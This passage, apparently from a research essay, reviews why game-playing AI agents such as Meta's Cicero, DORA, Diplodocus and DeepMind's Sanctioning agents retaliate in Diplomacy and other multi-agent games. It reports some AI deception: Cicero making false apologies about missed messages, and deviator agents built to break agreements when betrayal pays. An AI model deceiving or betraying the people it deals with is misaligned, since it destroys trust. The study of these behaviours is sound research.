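In the one-centre example, if the player with 17 centres takes Cicero's last one, that player reaches 18 and gets a score of 1. If the player with 16 takes it, the two tie on 17 and get 0.5 each. Cicero gets nothing either way. If people in this position usually block the player who betrayed them, Cicero will do the same, and a betrayer with 17 centres will get 0.5 instead of 1. To that player this would look like revenge, although the size of the loss had no effect on Cicero's choice.

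These thresholds could be much higher, because Cicero scales its anchor strengths by how much its expected score varies across simulated continuations of the position. Where the score hardly varies, as in a hopeless position, the scaling cuts λ to about a fifth. If that applies to the final choice, λ falls from 0.003 to about 0.0006, and people would have to prefer the attack by about 21 to 1, not 1.84 to 1, before Cicero gave up its last centre. Brown and colleagues describe the scaling in a passage about predicting players' policies, so it may not apply to the final choice. But they write that they scaled "all" the values, and a related adjustment for the first turn was meant to vary Cicero's own openings too. The uncertainty doesn't matter when two actions have exactly the same expected score, because human habit then determines the choice at any positive λ.

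Exact ties must be rare, however, because a neural network estimates the expected scores, and it will usually score two moves slightly differently even when the choice between them makes no real difference. With λ at 0.003, an error of 0.003 in favour of one move has the same effect as if people chose it 2.7 times as often. To avoid reading too much into near-equal estimates, the developers filtered messages by expected score only when the best and worst of eight candidates differed by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The choice of moves has no such threshold, so some of Cicero's attacks in lost positions could result from small errors in the value function.

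### Brown and Goff on revenge

The team included Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion according to Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Goff as saying that many human players "start getting motivated by revenge and CICERO never does that". In the Reddit session, in an answer posted by MetaAI_Official, Goff wrote that revenge is an understandable emotion but does not help anyone win at Diplomacy, and that Cicero "doesn't get tilted", games slang for playing badly out of frustration.

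Brown and Goff are mostly describing different positions, although Brown's remark about retaliation in lost positions, posted by MetaAI_Official in the same session, seems to contradict Goff's. Goff was agreeing with Emily Dinan, another member of the team, who had written that many people try to make another player lose out of revenge even when it leads them into bad strategic decisions. Brown was describing a position in which no choice can worsen the player's result. A program that follows the published rule will usually avoid revenge that would hurt its chances in a live game, but may still attack its betrayer once the game is lost.

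Bakhtin and colleagues give an example from a game in which Cicero, playing France, has been fighting England and proposes that they stop. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and it pulls back its own fleet. If England refuses, saying Cicero has been fighting it all game, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and sends its fleet against Edinburgh. In a third version, England accepts but asks Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

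The earlier fighting is the same in all three versions, but Cicero's response changes with its prediction of what England will do next. That fits Goff's description, since a player seeking revenge would have had reason to attack in each case. However, this is only one position, which the developers chose to illustrate how dialogue affects planning, and an angry person might also calm down when offered peace.

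Goff's "never" is too strong a description of Cicero's moves, even apart from exact ties, because Cicero will give up a little expected score for an action that is common enough among people. With λ at 0.003, it will sacrifice up to 0.007 for an action that people choose ten times as often as the best one, and almost 0.014, about a tenth of an average player's score, for one they choose a hundred times as often. If the common action were an attack on a player who had attacked first, Cicero would be retaliating at a loss. This would count as spite by the payoff definition, because the expected final score already includes any later benefit that the value function predicts, but the cause would still be a preference for human-like moves. Whether this ever happened in a game is unknown.

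### Testing the imitation explanation

Brown helped design Cicero, and the published formula confirms Brown's description of its objective. The explanation is therefore much better founded than an opponent's guess after losing a home centre. It is less informative about how Cicero behaves in games, and Brown wrote only that human-like play "may" involve retaliation.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often Cicero retaliated, in lost positions or any others. The supplement counts how often players supported one another's units. Cicero gave or received about as much of this help as its human opponents, 6.9 supports per game, although fewer of its supported moves went ahead (2.6 per game, against 3.5). There is no similar count of attacks on players who had attacked first. Later work on Cicero's games has concentrated on other questions. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024)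 analysed communication in two dozen games between Cicero and people. A LessWrong post, *we need to talk about cicero*, discusses a survey that searched the game transcripts for lying and betrayal.

Without that figure, it is hard to rule out that Cicero learned some of its retaliation from reward. In self-play training, its copies had to stay close to human habits, so if people tend to back off from a neighbour who retaliates, retaliation would have earned more reward there too. The value function could have learned this, since its inputs include the latest orders. A preference learned this way might carry over to lost positions, where an advantage of 0.002 in estimated value can decide the move.

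Self-play could equally have taught the opposite lesson. If people respond to retaliation by fighting harder, the value function should have learned that retaliating lowers Cicero's score. The value function clearly learned something useful about the game, but test results do not show what it learned about retaliation. In simulated games against six agents that only imitated people, Cicero averaged 32.0%, compared with 25.8% when the developers replaced its value function with one trained on human games alone.

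Cicero's planning left it little ability to retaliate as a deliberate warning. Bakhtin and colleagues write that it reasoned about dialogue only through players' actions on the current turn, and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Meta AI's announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), credits it with more foresight, describing it as working out that it will need a particular player later and planning how to win that player's favour. Bakhtin and colleagues' narrower account is the better guide to the algorithm. Cicero could not plan to threaten a neighbour and then carry out the threat so that its next one would be believed. It could account for any long-term benefit of retaliating only through its value function, which did not take messages as input.

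Imitation is also limited because the anchor policy does not have access to the whole game. Dinan said in the Reddit session that memory constraints restricted the models to a fixed window, typically a few turns of conversation. A betrayal from years earlier in the game can affect Cicero's estimate of what a person would do only if it has left traces on the board or somebody has mentioned it recently. Cicero could therefore copy a quick reprisal much more easily than a long grudge.

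It also matters which people Cicero copies. Its models take a player's rating, in five bands, as an input, and Brown and colleagues describe setting this to the top band during play so that Cicero would imitate better players. Goff thinks that Cicero, like strong human players, does not get tilted. If strong players seldom take revenge while they still have something to gain, Cicero has less revenge to copy in those positions. They may behave differently once they have lost and revenge can no longer hurt their result.

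Another player's message can also prompt an attack that looks human. In one test, a network trained only to imitate people gave a 94% probability to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although they had made no such agreement, and the network gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat them as a sign of one. Cicero's planning normally protects it from this trick by rejecting moves with low expected scores. In a lost position all the scores are low, so planning protects it much less. If a neighbour thanked Cicero for agreeing to attack a player who had betrayed it, Cicero might make the attack, and that player would probably take it for revenge.

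Researchers could test much of this, because Meta released the code and model files. They could take a set of lost positions, edit the recent orders so that a different neighbour had made the earlier attack, and see whether Cicero attacked that neighbour instead. Setting λ to zero in the final choice would then show whether the human-likeness term caused the switch. If Cicero still switched targets, the value function would be the likelier cause, though not the only possible one, since the anchor policy also helps to select the 35 candidates and predict the other players' moves.

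### Planned moves, not motives

Bakhtin and colleagues use "intent" in a technical sense, to mean a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is talking to. If the plan has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the language model might produce a request for that support. A plan to attack Trieste with two armies is the same intent whether the purpose is to capture the centre or to punish Austria. The developers considered richer kinds of intent, including ones that would set a message's tone, but these were harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

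Cicero meets part of what the intent explanation requires. Its value function estimates the final score of all seven players, so the program calculates how much an attack would lower the traitor's score. But it uses the traitor's expected score only to predict what the traitor will do. It chooses its own action based only on its own expected score and the probability that a human would choose that action, so its α is zero in the formula that assigns a value to harm. If the traitor's estimated loss doubled and those two quantities stayed the same, Cicero would make the same move.

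That leaves the anchor policy, the network that predicts human moves. People who take revenge often care how much it hurts, so to predict their moves well, the network might have learned to estimate the damage an attack would do. The harm to the traitor could then influence Cicero's choice, even though it appears nowhere in the rule. The network would use the harm to predict what a vengeful person would do, and Cicero would attack because the network gave the attack a high probability.

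## Diplomacy programs compared: self-play, human data and programmed punishment

Cicero learned from both human games and self-play, so its retaliation could come from either. Researchers have also built Diplomacy programs trained without human games, programs that stay close to human play, and programs whose objective includes punishment. Comparing them helps separate the possible causes, although most differ in more than one way.

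The first group plays no-press Diplomacy, also called Gunboat, in which players can't send messages, so they signal through their moves. For example, a player might order a unit to support a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking. An invasion is also a signal, and the invaded player has to decide whether it means war.

### Four agents against people

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent whose networks started with random settings and learned only from self-play, without human data. On each turn, one network proposes candidate actions for every player, and an algorithm searches for an approximate equilibrium among them, using a value function to score the results. DORA also tries altered versions of the candidates and keeps those that would do better.

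In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78% after a correction for luck. It did much worse in the seven-player game against unfamiliar players. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an older agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, where an equal share would be 14.3%, and one SearchBot among six copies of DORA scored 1.1%. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA again from a different random start. One agent from either run scored only about 3% to 8% when playing with six from the other run.

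This is probably because each training run settled on its own conventions. Suppose two neighbours want to attack a third player together. One has to attack while the other supports, and the support is wasted unless it matches the attack exactly. Either player can be the attacker if both expect it, but a player used to one arrangement will fail to coordinate with players used to the other. Responses to an invasion could vary in the same way. In one population, an invasion might end any chance of an alliance, while in another the two neighbours might keep cooperating because both still gain from it.

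*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared DORA with three agents that did use human data. BRBot, short for "best response", learned to maximize its score against six opponents that only imitated people. The two versions of Diplodocus learned from self-play with a penalty for straying from an anchor policy, as in Cicero's training. In training, Diplodocus-Low's copies used anchor strengths of 0.0001 and 0.1, while Diplodocus-High's used 0.01 and 0.1, which kept them closer to human play.

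After the first turn of a real game, both versions of Diplodocus chose their own moves with an anchor strength of 0.0001, a thirtieth of Cicero's. At that strength, if people choose one move ten times as often as another, their preference offsets a difference of only about 0.0002 in expected score. Diplodocus gave up almost no expected score to copy people directly, so the tie-breaking that could make Cicero retaliate in a lost position would have much less influence on it. Human habits could still affect Diplodocus through its value function, its candidate moves and its predictions about other players.

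All four agents entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one, and everyone was anonymous, so nobody could carry a grudge into the next game. Games ended at random, with a 20% chance in each game year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance in 1913. Players could therefore rarely be sure that a game was about to end, so retaliation might still deter later attacks.

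| Agent | Opponents in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies held closer to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies held more loosely to human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies with no human data | 13% | 32 |

The ranks include every player with at least five games and adjust for opponents' strength and starting country. Each average has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the order of the top three agents is uncertain. DORA's lower score is harder to attribute to chance. These scores measure success against people, which an agent could achieve by retaliating or by avoiding retaliation, so they don't show which it did.

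### Reviews by three experts

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to review games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played in which game. Each expert received seven games from each agent, one for each starting country, and no two experts reviewed the same game. They commented on the agents' strength and ability to cooperate, and two of their observations concern retaliation.

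Expert 1 wrote that DORA did not seem to "account for vindictiveness over always playing best". In one game, playing as Turkey, DORA repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Expert 3 made a similar complaint, that DORA attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it.

Both remarks are about whether DORA accounted for retaliation, and don't show whether it retaliated itself. They are still relevant to where grudges come from, because DORA trained only against copies of itself. If the copies had responded to attacks as people do, DORA should have learned to account for that response. Its failure to do so suggests that people keep fighting in some positions where the copies would have stopped.

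Expert 3 wrote that Diplodocus-High often tried to side with a player who was attacking it, and took this as a sign that it was bad at choosing allies. The habit didn't stop the agent from doing well overall, since it had the best average score among participants who played more than two games. Experts 1 and 2 also thought it was the most human-like of the four. An agent can therefore learn from human games and seem human-like to experts without reliably retaliating against its attackers.

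The reviews suggest that grudges are partly a human convention, which a program has to learn from people in order to anticipate them. If retaliation followed from good play alone, DORA should have expected it and Diplodocus-High should have had less reason to try to win over its attackers. The convention can still be worth following, because where most players punish invaders, a player who ignores invasions may become an easy target, even if the same forgiveness would work well among copies of Diplodocus.

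### How much the reviews can show

The evidence for this is weak. Seven games per agent is a small sample for each expert, and only Expert 3 reported that Diplodocus-High sided with attackers. But in another game, Expert 1 thought the same agent, playing France, accepted that it was under attack and fought on. Nobody counted how often any of the agents attacked a player who had attacked it.

The experts also disagreed about basic matters. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and Expert 3 called it very strong, but Expert 2 called it very weak. Expert 1 said Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate was low, while Expert 2 said it was very strong. The experts reviewed different games, which could explain some of the disagreement, but any single comment is still hard to rely on.

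DORA differed from Diplodocus in several ways besides its lack of human data. It used a different equilibrium search method, explored altered actions during training, and chose more random moves in the opening turns of its training games. It was also poor at predicting human moves in general, and all three experts criticised its tactics or its choice of fights. Its failure to predict revenge may be one example of this broader weakness.

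An agent called DNVI would make a closer comparison, but the experts did not review it. It trained much as DORA did, except that it started from networks trained on human games. Without an anchor policy, it still drifted away from human play during training. In games among programs, it scored 15% and DORA scored 13%.

The agents' limited memory is another complication. Bakhtin and colleagues gave their networks the current board, the previous board and recent orders, so these agents, like Cicero, had little ability to hold a long grudge. Expert 1 noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, as one would expect from a program with so little memory. The absence of long grudges in such an agent is not evidence that grudges don't help a player.

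People do not always hold grudges either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria, and Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres early on. Gunboat players would often treat that as an act of war. Diplodocus then built two fleets, which posed less of a threat to Austria, and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units where they needed no help. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate, but when he began working with Diplodocus and left some positions exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

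Zijlstra was cooperating at the time, so the attack was not retaliation. Reward is enough to explain it, since Diplodocus had an opening and took it. A grudge can protect a player from this kind of attack, because someone who had kept treating the first invasion as an act of war would have been harder to exploit.

According to Zijlstra, Cicero sometimes stopped replying to an ally, made a move the ally would dislike, and then apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. The ally often forgave this as an honest mistake if Cicero had not used the excuse on them before. Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned the excuse from human games, where players often use it after a silence. Whether people retaliate seems to depend on whether they believe the harm was deliberate, which fits McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak's account of revenge. A program that predicted retaliation only from the units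 on the board would not take this belief into account.

### Agents with punishment in their objective

DeepMind wrote retaliation directly into an agent's objective. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that had first imitated human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. They froze these networks and added a way for agents to propose and accept contracts that restrict what each side may do on the next turn, without exchanging sentences.

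The experiments used two kinds of contract. Under a peace contract, neither player may enter a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. The other kind specifies every order that both players will give. Baseline Negotiators, agents that negotiated contracts and always kept them, won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. With peace contracts, they won at most 1.56 times as often.

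Baseline Negotiators are easy to exploit. A Conditional Deviator agrees to contracts in the same way, then simulates the next turn assuming its partner will keep the agreement. It breaks the contract if its best move overall has a higher estimated value than its best move under the contract. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators they played against, in sets of 10,000 games with one to six deviators per game.

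Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. A Binary Negotiator responds to a broken contract by refusing all further agreements with the player who broke it. A Sanctioning agent goes further and changes its objective for the rest of the game. Until then it maximises its own estimated chance of winning. After a breach it maximises

own chance of winning − α × the deviator's chance of winning.

In the experiments α was 1, so a Sanctioning agent would give up one percentage point of its own chance to lower the deviator's by more than one. If several players have broken contracts with it, it subtracts all of their chances.

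Suppose that a Sanctioning agent has to choose between these two moves after a breach. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Own chance | Deviator's chance | Other five players' combined chance | Own minus deviator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Attack the deviator | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

A Baseline Negotiator would carry on, because 0.20 is more than 0.17, but the Sanctioning agent attacks, because 0.02 is more than −0.10. The attack lowers the agent's own chance by 0.03 and the deviator's by 0.15, which makes it costly punishment. The agent would make the same choice with any α above 0.2.

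The agent can choose the attack even if it deters no one. A Conditional Deviator's rule depends only on the value of the next position, not on past sanctions, so the attack will not make it more honest. If the agent doesn't recover the lost 0.03 later in the game, the attack also counts as spite in payoff terms.

### Results against deviators

The punishment worked best when many agents used it. When Sanctioning agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning agent. Binary Negotiators also reduced the deviators' advantage, but deviators could still keep some of it when only a few players refused to deal with them. Against honest partners, both types of defensive agent behaved exactly like Baseline Negotiators, so they kept the benefits of cooperation.

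A Conditional Deviator is unsophisticated because it breaks a contract for even a slight advantage, which provokes sanctions early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until breaking one would bring a large enough immediate gain and its opponents are weak enough to limit the damage from retaliation. From then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried many thresholds for both the gain and the opponents' strength, running more than 40,000 games per combination, with one deviator against six Sanctioning agents.

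| Result for the best thresholds | Peace contracts | Contracts for exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The best deviator broke about one contract in 500 with peace contracts, and about one in 330 with the other kind. It won only 1.7% more often than each Sanctioning agent, which would be about 14.5% of games against 14.25% if every game had a winner. It won more than half the games in which it broke a contract, but it would probably have won many of them anyway, because it waited for a favourable position before breaking one.

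The measure of the opponents' strength helps to explain why it waited so long. The measure is the smaller of two numbers, the chance that the deviator's strongest contract partner wins and the combined chance of all the players other than that partner and the deviator. If the deviator has a 0.60 chance, its partner 0.35 and the others 0.05 between them, the measure is only 0.05, even though the partner is strong.

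Late in the game, only two players may still have a real chance of winning. If one of them breaks an agreement with the other, the partner already has a strong reason to attack this deviator, because almost any chance of winning the deviator loses will go to the partner. Subtracting the deviator's chance of winning from the partner's objective therefore hardly changes which move is best, just as a preference for harming the opponent changes nothing in a two-player zero-sum game. The threat of sanctions matters most while several players can still win.

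Kramár and colleagues point out that human Diplomacy players sometimes behave similarly, keeping their promises for a long time before one decisive betrayal. The Learned Deviator's base networks were trained partly on human games, but the experimenters chose its thresholds by how often it won, so reward can explain when it betrays. The similarity to people may come from the structure of the game, which makes betrayal most advantageous when the victim can no longer do much about it.

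### Why punishment might not last

A game among seven Sanctioning agents is not quite in equilibrium, because replacing any one of them with a Learned Deviator would slightly raise that player's win rate. The Learned Deviator has only two adjustable thresholds, so a more flexible program might gain more.

Agents that sanction others also lose a lot once many players break their contracts. In the example above, the agent that attacked lost 0.03, while the other five players gained 0.18 in total, or 0.036 each if they shared it equally. An agent can benefit when others punish a deviator and do even better by not joining in. If the agents could keep learning, they might therefore stop punishing, and deviating would become advantageous again. Kramár and colleagues concluded from these incentives that the population was only near an equilibrium, whereas cooperation can be fully stable in a repeated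 prisoner's dilemma.

They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system of reputations, could make cooperation more secure. Either would give an agent a later benefit from punishing, as David's grudge did in the board games that Pimentel describes. In the experiment itself, the developers fixed the rule for punishing, so the agents had no choice about it. The experiment shows that punishment can discourage dishonesty, but not that agents would learn to punish by themselves.

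The sanctions may also be harsher than deterrence requires, since they last until the end of the game whatever the deviator does. Some language models are easier to appease. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had general-purpose models play the full game with messages, and recorded how each player rated the others on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. In one test, all the other players initially rated Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve those ratings. Sincere apologies and lies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. One small model, Mistral-Small, played all of Turkey's opponents, so other models may respond differently.

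### Harm without anger

*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), DeepMind's own summary of the work, describes the Sanctioning agent as "an opponent with a grudge" that doesn't take betrayal lightly. The program implements this grudge by subtracting one estimated probability from another. The agent has no separate state that represents anger, and it applies the same α however much the breach harmed its position.

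The Sanctioning agent punishes a player for breaking a contract, whether or not the breach did any damage. If a player agrees to move an army and leaves it where it is, the agent will turn against that player even if the change helped the agent. But if a player with whom it has no contract takes one of its home centres, the agent will not change its objective. Most breaches probably do some harm, so the response usually counts as retaliation, but the program enforces agreements and doesn't track the harm done to it.

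The Sanctioning agent nevertheless fits the intent explanation better than Cicero does, because it estimates how much a move would harm the deviator and chooses the move partly for that reason. Cicero's rule gives no weight to the other player's loss. In the example, if the attack had cut the deviator's chance only from 0.30 to 0.28, the Sanctioning agent's total would have been −0.11, and it would have carried on as before. A program can therefore aim to harm another player, and accept a loss of its own to do so, without any emotion.

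The cause is also clearer here than in the comparison of DORA with Diplodocus. Setting α to zero turns a Sanctioning agent into a Baseline Negotiator, and both use the same networks trained on the same human games. Any difference in how the two respond to a breach therefore comes from the term the developers added.

That term does not measure honesty or deterrence. The developers wanted agents to keep their agreements, so they made other agents want a deviator to lose, in the limited sense that their own totals rise when its chance of winning falls. Within a game, a Sanctioning agent harms the deviator whether or not anyone becomes more honest as a result. The gain in honesty appeared when the experimenters tuned a deviator against such agents and found that it won most often by keeping nearly all of its contracts.

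## Training experiments: agents that learn to hit back from reward

Sanctioning agents retaliate because their developers made retaliation part of the objective. Other researchers have trained agents from scratch in small games to see whether retaliation appears when it is not part of the objective. These agents have no human games or writing to learn from, so imitation cannot explain what they do. The experimenter can also change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes.

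### Pong with different rewards

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues varied the rewards in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A separate network controlled each paddle, using only the images on the screen. Both networks learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent estimates the long-run score of each action and usually takes the highest-scoring one.

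An agent that missed the ball always lost 1 point. The experimenters varied what its opponent received, from +1, as in ordinary Pong, down to −1, which penalised both agents for every miss. The table gives averages after training.

| Reward when the opponent misses | Hits per rally | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
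| −0.75 | 409.5 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 393 |

Changing one number was enough to make the agents cooperate instead of compete. The last two averages for hits are very rough because some rallies settled into a pattern that could continue indefinitely, while others ended early.

The agents had their shortest rallies when the reward was 0, although neither gained a point from the other's miss. One possible reason other than spite is that once the opponent misses, an agent is in no danger of missing the ball itself until somebody serves. At rewards of 0 or below, the agents had learned not to serve, so play usually resumed only when one of them took a random action, after about 400 frames.

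### Fighting over apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) uses a fruit-gathering game in which attacking is optional, unlike Pong, where an agent can hardly play without trying to make the other miss. Two agents move around a map and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam at the other. Hits earn no points, but two of them remove the other agent from the game for a while.

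Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out after being hit. During 40 million steps of training, agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also attacked more, probably because an attack brings reward only later, when the attacker has the apples to itself. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to attack. Larger networks attacked more than smaller ones, which Leibo and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival.

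Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, and each collected apples while the other was out. Their policies depended only on their current view of the map, so they had no memory of who had fired first, even though the exchange looks like a feud. Aggressive agents also attacked peaceful ones, which did worse than if they had fired back. Leibo and colleagues, who call removing a rival with the beam "tagging", write that "the only potential motivation for tagging is competition over the apples". An aggressive agent would gain just as much by attacking a rival that had done nothing.

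### Why independent learners defect

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that learn independently tend to learn to defect against everyone, so they rarely treat an attacker worse than a harmless player.

At the start of training, both agents act roughly at random. With the payoffs from the game theory section, cooperating with a partner who cooperates half the time earns an average of 1.5 points a round, while defecting earns 3, so both agents learn to defect. Once they have, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. Cooperation would earn more if the partner rewarded it and punished defection, but neither agent has learned to do so. Each agent also treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, so it cannot account for how its own behaviour might change what the other learns.

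Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested pairs of agents that remembered the previous round, which is all the memory tit-for-tat requires. The researchers even started each game as if both agents had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better whatever the partner did, which meant the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

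Evolutionary models often give more hopeful results, and Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why. In a population of defectors, a few tit-for-tat players lose a little to each defector but gain a lot when they meet each other, so their strategy can spread. When only two agents learn together, one that starts to reciprocate while the other still defects gains nothing, because it has no other reciprocators to meet.

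### Tit-for-tat with learned parts

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained two policies and wrote a rule for switching between them. In self-play, a pair of agents that each maximised their own reward learned a selfish policy, and a pair that maximised the sum of both rewards learned a cooperative one.

The tit-for-tat agent starts by playing the cooperative policy. When its partner departs from the move this policy recommends, the agent simulates how the game would continue after each of the two moves and works out how much the partner gained by deviating. It keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then goes back to cooperating.

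They tested the agent in Coins, a game in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table shows average scores.

| Agent's strategy | Its score against a copy of itself | Its score against a selfish partner | Score of a cooperative partner | Score of a selfish partner |
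|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |

A partner earns twice as much by cooperating with the tit-for-tat agent as by taking every coin. When the researchers trained a new, selfish agent against it, the new agent learned to cooperate.

The agent retaliates in response to what its partner gained and never calculates its own loss. If a partner hurt it out of pure spite, without profiting, the running total would not rise and the agent would keep cooperating.

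This agent learned from reward how to cooperate and how to compete, but the researchers supplied the rule for retaliating. It is therefore closer to the Diplomacy agents with hand-written sanctions than to an agent that discovers retaliation through training.

### Learning that anticipates the opponent's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, left out any such rule and changed how agents learn. Their method, known as LOLA, takes account of the fact that the opponent is learning too. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected scores. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase

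V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

whereas a LOLA learner adjusts it to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the change the opponent would make to its policy in one ordinary learning step of size η. Suppose the first agent becomes slightly more likely to defect after the opponent defects. Defection then earns the opponent less, so its next learning step moves it towards cooperation, which raises the first agent's score. Unlike an ordinary learner, a LOLA learner includes this future gain when it adjusts its policy.

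Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent scores −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0% with LOLA and 20.8% with ordinary learning. The average scores were −1.06 and −1.98, so the ordinary learners were defecting almost all the time. These agents could calculate exactly how each adjustment to their strategies would affect their scores. When they had to estimate this from sample games, the probability of tit-for-tat with LOLA fell to 66.4%.

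The trained policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It contains no estimate of what the opponent will lose, so an agent following it cannot be retaliating in order to cause that loss. Training did use the opponent's score, but only to predict what the opponent would learn. The agent would retaliate even in the last round, because the policy doesn't take into account how many rounds are left.

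*COLA* (2022) describes a flaw in LOLA. The method assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. Each then acts as if it could shape the other's learning without having to adapt in return, which *COLA* calls "arrogant". Tit-for-tat still emerged in the experiments of Foerster and colleagues, but those experiments do not show that agents that model each other accurately would learn it.

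### Not knowing who is a friend

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) kept the ordinary learning method and changed the rewards. In each training game, the program randomly divided the agents into groups whose members shared some of their rewards. An agent might receive a large share of another's points in one game and none in the next. Each agent saw only a noisy estimate of these shares, and a separate draw set how noisy that agent's estimate was.

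An agent that does not know whether its partner shares its rewards has to judge from the partner's behaviour, and reciprocity becomes a way of dealing with that uncertainty. A partner that cooperates probably shares the agent's rewards, so cooperating in return is likely to increase the agent's own reward, while a partner that defects probably does not share them.

Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with no shared rewards and no uncertainty. Agents trained in the usual selfish way defected against everyone. Those trained with uncertain reward sharing cooperated with each other and defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their aggression was not indiscriminate. Reciprocity never appeared when group members shared all rewards equally and knew who their partners were.

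In a version with three agents, the trained agent watched one player defect against or cooperate with another, then played against the one it had watched for the first time in the final round. It was more likely to defect if that player had defected. This resembles how David's friends used his record in earlier games to decide whom to attack, but it wasn't retaliation, because the defector had never harmed the agent. Agents were much less reliable when they had to track two other players' records over several rounds, and learned to do so only if some of their training partners were older versions of themselves.

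The sharing weights in these experiments were never negative, so no agent received a reward for another's loss. Agents also got no reward for retaliation as such. LOLA and Baker's result together show that agents can learn to retaliate selectively from reward, without human examples or any preference for harm.

The experiment also shows that retaliation can persist after its original purpose is gone. In training, defection was a sign that the partner probably did not share the agent's rewards. In the test, every agent could see that nobody shared rewards, but agents still retaliated against defection. An observer who knew only the rules of the test might look for a benefit from retaliating there and miss that the behavior came partly from the training games.

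### Paying to punish

An agent that defects against a defector loses no reward in that round. Punishment that reduces the punisher's own reward is harder to learn, because the loss is immediate, while any improvement in the target's behaviour comes later and may benefit everyone else as much as the punisher.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) let several kinds of learning agent punish others by giving up some of their own reward to reduce another agent's. Most failed to use this option effectively, and ordinary independent learners went on behaving selfishly. One comparison method gave agents extra reward for punishing. In the coin game, both of its agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. The extra reward is enough to explain this behaviour, though an observer might well call it malicious.

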